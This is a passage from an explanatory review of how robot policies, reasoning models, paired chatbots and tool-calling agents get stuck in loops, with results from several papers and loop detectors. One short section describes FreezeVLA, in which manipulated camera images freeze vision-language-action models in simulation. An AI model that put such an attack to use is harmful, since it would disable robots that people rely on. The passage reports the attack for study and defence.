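Some stalls end when the robot gets a different instruction. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied two general-purpose policies in simulated kitchens, where a task might be to put a croissant in a pan and then turn on the stove. One policy was a vision-language-action model, and the other was a world action model, which also predicts the next frames of video. A run counted as stalled when no subgoal changed status for 320 steps, so a stalled arm could still be moving.

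The researchers collected 500 stalled states and restarted the simulator from each one several times. With the original instruction, 97% of the continuations made no further progress within 320 steps. They then replaced the instruction with the next unfinished subgoal, such as turning on the burner, and changed nothing else. The share of continuations that completed the next subgoal rose 4.6-fold.

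Paraphrasing the original instruction raised completion by only 1.3 points, with a 95% interval that included zero, so new wording alone didn't have this effect. When the instruction named the wrong step, the arm completed the whole task less often than with the original instruction.

Each such success shows that the robot could continue from that state using a skill the policy already had, because the network's weights and the starting state were the same and only the words differed. Tao and colleagues conclude that the robot has the skill but lacks the next step.

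That conclusion is too broad to cover all the stalls. Completion rose by 10.5 points, from about 3% to about 13%, so roughly 87% of continuations still failed to complete the next subgoal in time. In separate tests of single skills, the same policies succeeded 79.2% and 86.2% of the time. If the robots had lacked only the next instruction, their completion rate would probably have been much closer to those figures. Some robots may have stalled in positions where the skill no longer worked, for instance after knocking an object out of reach. Others may have needed more time, since the advantage of the correct instruction kept growing up to 640 steps.

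The correct instruction in this test came from a program that could read the simulator's records. A vision-language model that saw only the camera images achieved 91% of that gain. Tao and colleagues used such a model as a coach to collect successful runs, replaced the coach's instructions in the recordings with the original task instruction, and trained the world action model on the relabeled runs.

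| World action model | Coach during the test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 47.4% |
| Original | yes | 41.9% |
| Trained on more human demonstrations | no | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own successes | no | 51.9% |
| Trained on successes with a coach that saw images | no | 56.8% |
| Trained on successes with a coach that read the state of the objects | no | 59.3% |

The further training changed only the part of the network that predicts video, not the part that turns these predictions into movements. This is more evidence that the network already had many of the necessary skills. Replacing the coach's instructions was essential, because without that step the success rate was only 51.7%.

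Having the coach present during the test made the original policy worse. With the coach, the policy completed 28.7% of the runs it had failed alone, which adds about 15 points to its success rate. But its total fell to 41.9%, so it must have completed only about 57% of the runs it had managed alone. Part of that loss may be ordinary variation between runs, but the researchers also report that the coach redirected runs that were going well.

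One way to avoid this is to leave the policy alone while it makes progress, as the supervising model RoboHarness-Zero does in *Body and Soul* (2026). If the robot stalls or goes for the wrong object, the supervisor first rewrites the instruction. If that isn't enough, it briefly steers the arm itself and then hands control back. In one example, the gripper reached an open drawer but failed to grasp the peeler inside. The supervisor guided the gripper to the peeler, and the policy finished the task. Steering could help in the many cases where the right instruction alone doesn't.

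### Motions with a single resting point

Pushes and coaching deal with a trap after the robot has entered it. Another approach is to train the policy so that its goal is the only attractor. *Stable Motion Primitives via Imitation and Contrastive Learning* (Pérez-Dattari and Kober, 2023) does this for reaching movements, in which a robot must arrive at one known position from anywhere in its workspace.

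Their network takes the robot's position x and outputs a velocity. The researchers treat the output of its middle layer as a point y in a second space. There they define a simple motion that always ends at y_goal, the point that corresponds to the goal:

velocity of y = α × (y_goal − y), with α > 0

This is the continuous version of the robot that halves its distance to the goal. It has no resting point other than y_goal. The robot's own motion has the same property if two conditions hold:

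- As the robot moves, y follows this simple motion.
- Only the goal position x_goal corresponds to y_goal.

The first condition ensures that y approaches y_goal from any start, and the second means that x must then approach x_goal. The robot can't stop at any other position because y would stop too, and y can stop only at y_goal, which corresponds only to x_goal.

Pérez-Dattari and Kober add two penalties to ordinary behaviour cloning to enforce the conditions. One grows as y departs from the simple motion. The other applies when two successive values of y are too close together, which discourages standing still. They tested the result on 30 handwriting movements from 1,225 starting points each, or 36,750 runs.

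| Training | Runs that missed the goal |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning alone | 36.5% |
| With both penalties, fixed α | 0.0054% |
| With both penalties, learned α | 0% |

Some of the cloned movements ended in spurious attractors and others drifted away from the goal. The penalties removed both problems with hardly any loss of accuracy. The middle row corresponds to two failures in 36,750 runs, which a smaller test would probably have missed.

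The proof guarantees success only if both conditions hold everywhere in the workspace. Training checks them only at sampled points, so the researchers also had to test the finished policy. They also had to stop movements at the edge of the workspace, because the training doesn't cover anything outside it.

The demonstrations must also be compatible with a single velocity at each position. If a person draws a loop, the pen crosses its own path and leaves the crossing point in two different directions. A policy that receives only the position can't reproduce both. On a set of such drawings, 9.3% of runs missed the goal. Adding the pen's velocity to the state let the policy distinguish the two passes through the crossing point, and every run succeeded.

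The method also relies on other systems to supply the positions of the robot and the goal and to carry out the requested movement. The largest state it handled had six numbers. A camera-based policy that picks up loose objects doesn't meet these requirements, because the gripper can reach the correct position even if it dropped the glass on the way.

*Geometry-aware Policy Imitation* (2025) has a similar limit. Its policy combines movement along the demonstrated path with a pull towards the nearest point on it. The paper measures progress with V = ½d², where d is the distance to the path. Movement along the path doesn't change d, because it is perpendicular to the shortest line back. The pull reduces d, so V keeps falling until the robot is on the path. The paper proves this only for what the motors control directly, not for the objects the robot handles. It also doesn't prove that the robot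 reaches the end of the path. If the weight on forward movement were zero, which the proof allows, the robot would return to the path and stop halfway along it.

Even for an arm's orientation, a policy may be unable to have only one resting point. *POIL* (2026), which learns from one demonstration, proves that its rotations are "almost-globally" stable, meaning that almost every starting orientation leads to the goal. Three other orientations, each half a turn from the goal, are also resting points, but they are unstable, so a small disturbance can move the robot off them.

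For policies that act on camera images, *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) limits its guarantee to a set of states in which the goal stays visible and the vision system recognises it. The paper acknowledges that this set is hard to find and depends on the policy. A push needs no such set, or even a known goal position, but it doesn't guarantee that the arm will finish.

### Freezing on purpose

An attacker can also deliberately make a robot freeze. *FreezeVLA* (2025) reports that manipulated camera images made vision-language-action models stop responding to instructions. The attacks succeeded 76.2% of the time on average across three models and four sets of robot tasks. A single image could work with many instructions, so rewording the instruction may not free the robot.

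A movement threshold should still detect that the arm has stopped, although it can't distinguish an attack from ordinary idling. Pushing the arm would help only if it changed the policy's input enough to break the effect, which these experiments did not test. The attacks required access to the model's internal parameters and were run only in simulation, so the success rate is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could freeze a physical robot.

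## Reasoning models that repeat themselves

A language model can get stuck writing the same sentence over and over, much as a stalled robot arm sends its motors nearly the same command at every step. The problem is most common in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. A stuck model usually continues until it reaches its output length limit and never gives an answer. These loops can occur even when extra steps earn no reward, unlike the repetition in the padded solutions described in the section on the racing boat.

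### A policy whose state is a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The text is the state, the next token is the action, and the environment only appends that token to the text. As with the padded solutions, the text keeps growing, so a loop is only an approximate cycle, in which the latest passage matches the previous one but has more text before it. In principle, the extra text could help the model escape the loop, as the list of rejected labels did in the clothing experiment.

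Under greedy decoding, the model always adds the most probable token, which makes it a deterministic policy. Otherwise it draws the next token at random, and the temperature, T, sets how random the draw is. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lowering T makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn, and T = 0 means greedy decoding.

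To show that such a loop is an attractor, researchers need evidence that runs stay in it and return to it after a small disturbance.

### How often reasoning models loop

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often nine open reasoning models looped on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer. An answer counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. In the model names below, "1.5B" means 1.5 billion parameters.

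| Model | Answers that loop under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Llama 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

The criterion is strict to exclude harmless repetition. When the researchers required only 10 tokens repeated 10 times, QwQ-32B's share rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a long expression that the solution needed several times.

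The last three rows are the most informative. OpenThinker3 learned by distillation, training on text written by a teacher model. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop only as often as the teacher. The 1.5B student loops about seven times as often, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in what it learned.

Harder problems also led to more loops. The 1.5B student looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% to easy ones. The two Phi-4 models, however, looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck announcing that they would present it, which can happen only if they solve the problem first.

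### Why the easy step wins

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher has probability p of going back over something it has already established and probability 1 − p of taking the correct next step. Going back is easy to imitate, but the correct step depends on the problem. Suppose also that the student can't tell which of n steps, each correct for some problem, is correct for this one.

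Training rewards the student for assigning high probability to what the teacher wrote. If q₀ is the student's probability of going back and q₁ to qₙ are its probabilities for the n candidates, training maximises

p × log q₀ + ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. The maximum of such a sum is where each probability equals the weight in front of its logarithm. So q₀ = p, and each candidate gets (1 − p)/n. The student has learned the correct overall frequencies, but it has had to divide the teacher's 1 − p among n candidates.

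With p = 0.3, the teacher gives the correct step a probability of 0.7 and going back 0.3. With n = 5, the student gives each candidate 0.14 and going back 0.3, so greedy decoding goes back every time. Three candidates are enough to cause this, because each then gets only 0.7/3, or about 0.23.

Pipis and colleagues tested this on a small artificial task. A start point leads to a root, where five separate paths begin, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The training walks move one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the root offers a choice of paths, and an earlier study had found that language models fail to learn this choice. The researchers trained a network of about 85 million parameters on two million of these walks.

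If the network divides its probability at the root as the formula predicts, the temperature has the following effect.

| Temperature | Chance of jumping back from the root | Average jumps back before taking a path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | never takes a path |

The trained network behaved roughly as the formula predicts. At a temperature of 0.2, it jumped back from the root an average of 6.2 times per walk. Under greedy decoding, many walks went back and forth between the start and the root until they ran out of tokens, and only 5.5% reached the goal, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. Some walks probably escaped the loop because the network sees the whole walk, whereas the formula assumes a student that sees only its current position.

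The researchers then shortened the paths, which made the choice at the root easier to learn. The loops almost disappeared, and nearly every walk reached the goal.

### Returning to the same mistake

A student can also loop when no single step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, each training walk takes one of the five paths with equal probability, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. A perfect student would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities differ slightly from this, and it tends to give the same paths higher probabilities on every visit. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable option, so even a tiny difference determines which path the network takes.

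The network reached the goal in only 44% of greedy walks, and it entered its most visited path 11.8 times on average. Its first choice stayed the same between consecutive visits to the root in 80% of cases. The network could be copying its earlier choices, which would explain part of this. But its second choice, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same in 60% of cases, so the preference must come partly from what the network learned.

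The two causes can combine. In a version with ten paths, the training walks take the correct path half the time and divide the other half equally among four wrong ones. Suppose the student has just returned from a wrong path. It can now recognise that path, so it gives it the probability such a path had in training, which is 0.5/4, or 0.125. It still can't distinguish the other nine, so it divides the remaining 0.875 equally among them, about 0.097 each. The wrong path it just took is now the most probable single choice. In this version, only 15% of greedy walks reached the goal.

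Changing the training data removed the loops in the five-path task. When the training walks were generated with 0.1 less probability on each path already visited, the network never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. One version of the clothing classifier escaped by the same rule, but here the network learned the rule from examples.

### Repetition that strengthens itself

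When a model repeats itself, the growing text often makes further repetition more likely, even though the model could use that text to recognise the loop. Pipis and colleagues found that in two looping answers by OpenThinker3 1.5B, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 once the final loop had begun.

A few repetitive texts in the training data are enough to cause this. Suppose one training walk in 1,000 is a pure loop that only shuttles between the start and the root. A round trip has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, in an ordinary walk and 1 in a pure loop, so each round trip multiplies the odds that the walk is a pure loop by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The odds start at 1 to 999, but the probability of a pure loop reaches 34% after four round trips and 92% after six. A student that has learned these frequencies well will then predict another round trip with near certainty.

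Pipis and colleagues added looping walks to the training data at exactly this rate. The probability of jumping back climbed towards 1 in most greedy walks, and at a temperature of 0.2 the average number of jumps rose from 6.2 to 33.5.

If a loop strengthens itself quickly enough, most runs can stay in it forever, even though each has some chance of leaving at every step. The first section showed that an agent with a constant chance q of leaving a trap gets out after 1/q steps on average. Suppose instead that the chance is 10% at the first repetition and halves with each one after that. The chance of never leaving is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%.

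### What a higher temperature leaves unrepaired

In all the open reasoning models, looping decreased as the temperature rose, and it largely disappeared at high temperatures. But the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer answers than their teacher. Raising the temperature had got them out of the loops without correcting the probabilities that caused them.

In the artificial task, this can make walks much longer. In one version, the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths and took the correct one with probability 0.5 at each visit to the root. A perfect student needs two visits on average to pick the correct path, while one that divides a probability of 0.7 equally among five paths needs about seven. At a temperature of 1, the trained network's walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect student. The network reached the goal in 72% of walks within a token limit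 that a perfect student would almost never exceed. In the version where all paths were equally likely, the network's errors were small, and its walks at the same temperature averaged 29.6 steps, compared with 29.9 for a perfect student.

Pipis and colleagues suggest correcting the errors in training, for instance by adding short hints to the teacher's text where the student finds it hard to predict. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, describes a more direct repair. The developers collected the models' own looping answers and found the token at which each loop began. They then trained the models to prefer other tokens already ranked as plausible at that point by the models themselves. They did this for all six models, which range from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters.

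### From the artificial task to real models

The artificial task shows that these mechanisms can produce loops in a network of the same general type as a language model, but not that they cause the loops in contest answers. In the task, each action is a single token and the researchers know the correct one. In a real answer, many different sentences can express the same step, so nobody can count the n candidates or measure p. Pipis and colleagues also had to retrain their networks because of an error in the handling of filler tokens. The main conclusions held, but some details changed, including how strongly repetition reinforced itself when the paths were equally likely.

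The experiment that best connects their work to real models uses two answers by OpenThinker3 1.5B. In one, a probability problem about twelve letters grouped into pairs, the model kept restating that the letters of each pair are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had both the student and the teacher continue it. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for a useful idea. It found a useful idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

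A different policy gets out of the state reached just before that loop, so the text there is a trap state for the student rather than a dead end. The student's low rate is also consistent with it assigning too little probability to the useful step.

In the other answer, the student was counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, and after repeating the same mistake several times it got stuck listing the same sums. When the researchers gave the teacher the text up to this point, all five of its greedy continuations got stuck too. This complicates the account, because a long confused passage may be enough to trap a better model. At a temperature of 0.7, however, 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations made progress, compared with 10 of the student's.

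These tests come close to showing an attractor, because random sampling is a disturbance and 40 of the student's 50 disturbed runs made no progress within 2,000 tokens. But a run can make no progress without returning to the original loop, and the tests cover only two answers by one small model.

### Circular reasoning

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside the models as they begin to loop. They wrote 700 problems of types that tend to cause loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. The models repeated either digits or whole statements. Digit loops occurred in all types of model, while statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. For example, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B repeated statements on 10.4% of the problems, compared with 1.7% for its base model.

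Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Their figures suggest that the effect of size depends on the model family. Among the distilled Qwen models, the total loop rate fell from 62% at 7B to 50% at 32B. Among the Qwen3 models, it stayed between 27% and 31% from 8B to 32B. The closed models looped less, at 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when both reasoned at length, though stronger models have since replaced them.

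The researchers tracked how a loop of statements formed by recording the network's internal activity for each sentence and sorting the sentences into 200 groups by similarity. The sentences were already cycling through the same few groups before the wording repeated. The model was making the same points in different words. It had often reached an impasse and kept starting again with "But" or "Wait".

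Once the model began repeating itself exactly, its uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero, and its internal activity at matching words became nearly identical from one repetition to the next. Duan and colleagues attribute the loop's persistence to attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens. Attention concentrates on the beginning of the text and on the most recent tokens, so once the recent text is repetitive, the model has little other text to draw on. *LoopGuard* (2026) also describes repetition as a low-uncertainty state that reinforces itself and is hard to leave.

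The difference between successive rounds shrinks towards zero, which is good evidence that a single run closes in on a cycle. The evidence about the basin of attraction is weaker. Loops of digits persisted even at a temperature of 1, so they survive a good deal of randomness, but the researchers did not push a run out of a loop to see whether it would return. Their phrase "semantic attractor" goes somewhat beyond these results.

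*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) separates tight and soft loops from unfinished answers in which the model is still correcting itself at the token limit and has not settled into exact repetition. A longer limit might let some of these answers finish, so they could be slow runs rather than traps.

### Paraphrases that alternate

An exact return becomes possible if each new text replaces the old one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. If P is the model's paraphrase, the loop is

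text(n+1) = P(text(n))

Most of the sentences began to alternate between two wordings, although a vast number were possible. With GPT-4o-mini, for instance, a sentence about the filibuster switched between "In this way" and "In this manner", with matching changes later in the sentence.

The researchers measured this with the edit distance, the share of the text that has to change to turn one version into another. Their score is 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. The English scores included 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. In one of their tests, a single paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68 from its source, and unrelated paraphrases at that distance would score 0.32. The cycles are therefore strong but not exact. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1,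 but comparisons between all pairs of rounds clearly showed the alternation.

The instruction helps explain why the cycle has two steps. Each paraphrase has to differ from its source, and the version before the source is a valid paraphrase to which the model already assigns high probability. When the researchers also showed the model that earlier version and required the new paraphrase to differ from both, the cycle grew to three steps, as expected from this explanation.

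Wang and colleagues also tried to break the cycle. It persisted when they changed the instructions at random or rotated among four different models, and raising the temperature did not break it until the text became nonsense. Editing 5% of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, and to 0.62 when they swapped words around.

This case fits the word "attractor" best of those in this section, because the process kept settling down after researchers repeatedly disturbed it. But the score measures only whether a disturbed text still alternates between two versions, not whether they are the same two as before. A swapped word could move the text into a different two-step cycle nearby, and every source sentence has at least one cycle of its own. Researchers could test this by disturbing a text once, letting the process continue undisturbed,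 and comparing the versions before and after.

The paper reports similar cycles for other tasks. Translating back and forth between two languages had the highest score, 0.87, but that task alternates by design, so its score shows only that the wording stabilizes.

### Two copies in conversation

The loosest use of "attractor" concerns topics of conversation. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety tests, describes conversations between two copies of the model with almost no instructions. In 90–100% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then moved to profuse thanks and spiritual themes, and by the 30th turn most conversations were about cosmic unity or similar themes. Many ended in emoji or near silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations analyzed, 96 times on average, and one conversation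 contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says that nobody trained the model for it. In tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations still reached this state within 50 turns. Conversations can therefore reach it even when they start far from it.

Another test weakens the case because the copies, when allowed to end the conversation, did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual exchange. The state may therefore depend on the copies having to continue after they have nothing left to say. Anthropic did not report interrupting a conversation in this state to see whether the copies would return to it.

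One possible explanation is that each copy sends back a slightly stronger version of its partner's enthusiasm, as Ko and Geiping (2026) mention in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. An increase of 10% per turn would multiply the enthusiasm about 17-fold over 30 turns. But when Ko and Geiping had copies of a model discuss controversial topics for 20 turns, the copies' opinions settled at a level typical of the model instead of growing more extreme.

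Ko and Geiping converted each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Conversations between copies of one model started close to those of other models, then moved to their own region. Each model's conversations reached similar regions in repeated runs, and the models also separated when neither copy had to argue for a side. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins", a term they say is an analogy.

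One of Ko and Geiping's measures is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. It divides the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own end points. They treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models they list exceed 1. But the average squared distance between two sets equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of both sets, so the ratio can never fall below 1. Two sets with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. The repeated runs are better evidence that the regions are real.

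Pairing a model with a different one can move the conversation away from the region where it usually ends up. Averaged over its partners, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way towards its partner's usual region, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only 27%. But a new partner changes the rule that produces the conversation, so this doesn't test whether the original region would pull a disturbed conversation back.

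Models other than Claude Opus 4 also reach the spiritual state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team reached it in the first half of their conversations and stayed there, though some other conversations never did. Its form also varies among Claude models. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 but performativity for Claude Opus 4.6. A related summary, *Section 7*, reports that 55% of the conversations between copies of Claude Mythos Preview ended in circular talk about being unable to conclude.

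These results show that conversations between copies are fairly predictable, but "attractor" is still mostly an analogy. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) points out that claims about basins are more fragile for language models than for systems whose states follow a known rule, because observers see only the text, and that text is partly random.

A long exchange isn't necessarily a loop either. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe an owner who shut down a software agent because it seemed to be caught in an endless conversation with another, when in fact a person had been prompting the two every few messages. The researchers then set up such an exchange deliberately by telling two agents to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Their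 instruction had no end point, and the conversation progressed to designing a protocol for coordinating their work.

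## Software agents that repeat the same step

Language models can also get stuck when they act through software. A tool-calling agent is a language model connected to programs such as a search engine, a file system or a database. At each step, the model writes a request, called a tool call. The software runs it and adds the result, called the observation, to the model's input. The agent's state therefore includes both the text of the run so far and the condition of everything the tools can change.

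*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent searched for the next unvisited server from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at that position. The agent should then have marked this server as visited but did not, so when it later sent the same request twice more, it got the same answer.

Their test counts a step as a repeat if an earlier step in the run made the same call and returned exactly the same observation. Differences in spacing or argument order don't matter. A call that returns something new doesn't count, since agents often have good reason to try again. For example, a program that failed once may work after the agent has fixed it.

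### When a repeat becomes a trap

Chen and colleagues count a run as looping if it contains at least one repeat. By this definition the server-counting run looped, although the agent eventually marked the server and moved on. One repeat wastes a step but doesn't show that the agent is in a trap state.

OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, a documentation page for an open-source agent platform, sets a higher bar. The detector looks for these patterns and can halt the run when it finds one:

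| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Same action, same observation | 4 times |
| Same action, an error each time | 3 times |
| Messages in a row without user input or progress | 3 messages |
| Two action–observation pairs that alternate | 6 cycles |

The detector also looks for repeated errors about the length of the model's input. A cycle of three different calls matches none of these patterns. The detector compares the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, so it could miss an agent that repeats a command but words its reason differently each time.

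An agent that repeats the same step four times may not be permanently stuck. Suppose that after each call, an agent has a 50% chance of making the same call again, regardless of its earlier steps. After a first call, the chance that the next three are identical to it is one in eight. Even after four identical calls, the agent will take an average of only two more steps to do something different.

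OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, has a detector that by default records the second identical call, blocks the third and stops the run at the sixth. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* describes another option, which hands the next turn to a stronger model and then switches back. This could work well when the trap is specific to the weaker model, since the stronger model is a different policy.

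### Agents that lose the record of their actions

Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments in CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling tools. Each run had a limit of 30 turns. Their main agent used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with greedy decoding. It looped in 29.0% of runs even when its input contained the whole history.

Long histories don't fit in a model's input, so agent software often replaces older steps with a summary. In these experiments, the software did so whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens. It kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the model summarised the rest. The share of looping runs rose to 57.3%, and the share of tasks solved fell from 31.7% to 25.1%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 64.7% of runs looped.

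To test whether the missing record caused the repeats, the researchers rebuilt 300 histories and had the model choose the next step eight times from each. The agent repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples when the text included that call and its result, and in 48.8% when this record was removed. The list of rejected labels in the clothing experiment similarly kept the agent from repeating a guess.

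Another test showed which part of the record matters by varying what the text contained about the repeated call at 150 points where the agent had looped.

| Text about the call | Samples in which the agent made it |
|---|---|
| None, because the agent had not made it yet | 73.7% |
| A note that the agent had proposed it | 73.9% |
| The same note, with the result it would return | 29.0% |
| The full history, including the call and its result | 16.5% |
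| The full history without that record | 53.3% |

A note about the intention alone had no effect, but adding the result more than halved the repeats.

Even with full histories, 29.0% of runs looped. With summaries, a similar share (25.2%) repeated a call whose exact wording was still in the text, and another 32.1% repeated only calls that the software had already summarised. Adding a list of past actions to the summary didn't help, and 62.7% of those runs looped.

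Anthropic found a similar problem in Claude Code, its programming agent. A bug kept removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history, and users reported that the agent forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

Summaries also increased looping in Google's Gemini models. On the same tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs with full histories and in 61.9% of runs long enough to trigger a summary, 1.9 times as often. The rate across all full-history runs was lower, at 21.3%. Measured against that rate, looping was 2.9 times as common with summaries, but the larger gap may partly reflect run length, because longer runs offer more chances to repeat a call.

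### Training on the agent's own escapes

Chen and colleagues used the loops as training data. For each repeat, they looked for the first later step in the same run that was neither a repeat nor the same call. They labeled the repeat y⁻, the action to avoid, and the later step y⁺, the action to prefer. They attached both to x, the text the model received just before the repeat. In the server example, y⁻ is the search and y⁺ is marking the server as visited.

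This method needs no correct answers and no successful runs. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from runs that failed.

The researchers trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. If π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the original, the margin for a pair is

z = ln[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − ln[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

and training minimises

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−βz))], with β = 0.05

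At the start, π equals π_ref, so z is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as z rises. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, the model can reduce it by making the repeat less likely without making the escape more likely.

In the training logs, the average log-probability of the repeats fell from −40.6 to −132.6, and that of the escapes fell from −44.0 to −51.1. The margin is the change for the escapes minus the change for the repeats, or −7.1 + 92.0 = 84.9. A pair with that margin has a loss of about 0.014.

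Looping fell sharply in all four of these models, each trained on its own runs.

| Model | Looping runs, before | Looping runs, after | Tasks solved, before | Tasks solved, after | Steps, before | Steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 15.00 | 4.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 19.4% | 17.51 | 5.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% | 15.28 | 8.18 |
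| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% | 13.54 | 8.82 |

Shorter runs have fewer chances to repeat a step, but that doesn't explain the whole drop. Among the sixth to tenth steps of the Qwen3-8B runs that got that far, the share of repeats fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

The repeat and the escape in each pair both contributed to the reduction in looping. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only to imitate the escapes, 37.7% of runs still looped. When they kept the repeats but replaced each escape with a random action from the same history, 41.9% looped.

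The trained agent often avoids a loop by finishing early. The researchers compared the next steps that the original and trained agents chose at 250 points where the original had looped. Repeats fell from 15.6% of steps with the original agent to 6.0% with the trained one, while final answers rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. Recorded escapes hardly changed, from 20.8% to 19.2%.

Finishing early did not measurably lower Qwen3-8B's success rate. On 164 tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. The trained and original agents both succeeded in 30.1% of their runs on these tasks, but the trained agent took an average of 2.7 steps and the original took 13.0.

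Chen and colleagues also prove that an agent that can't recognise repeats can avoid them only by doing less. Suppose that, given the text the agent has, each action after the first summary has a probability of at least δ of being a repeat. If the agent takes W such actions on average, it makes at least δW repeats on average. To keep that average below ε, W can be at most ε/δ. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the agent can take no more than 2.5 actions after the summary on average. To do more work without more repeats, it has to lower δ by getting better at telling new actions from old ones.

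### Do loops cause failure?

Runs with a loop failed more often than runs without one in all six models that Chen and colleagues compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of runs without one. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 85% and 68%. But a hard task could cause both the loop and the failure, in which case removing the loop would not solve the task.

A calculation helps separate the two explanations. If loops caused the whole difference in failure rates, the gain from training should equal that difference multiplied by the drop in the share of looping runs. For Qwen3-8B, the expected gain is 17.2 × 0.512, or about 8.8 percentage points, but the actual gain was 0.8 points. For Qwen3-14B, the expected gain is 23.1 × 0.306, or about 7.1 points, and the actual gain was 7.2 points.

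The close match for the larger model is partly luck. Its result after training comes from one run through 300 tasks, with a 95% margin of error of nearly 6 points, and the training may have improved the model in other ways. Even so, loops seem to be mainly a symptom of failure in the 8B model and at least partly a cause of it in the larger ones. This may be because the small model often has no useful step to take once it leaves a loop.

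Two other results for Qwen3-8B support this, showing that the small model can solve more tasks without looping less. When the researchers sampled actions at a temperature of 0.7 instead of using greedy decoding, looping rose to 63.3% and the share of tasks solved rose to 29.3%. When they trained the model only on pairs from other environments, looping barely changed, at 55.3%, while the share of tasks solved rose to 31.3%.

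A program that blocked repeated calls gave a similar picture. It refused to run them and returned the earlier result with a warning.

| Qwen3-8B agent | Tasks in which it proposed an earlier call | Runs in which a repeat was carried out | Tasks solved | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8% | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
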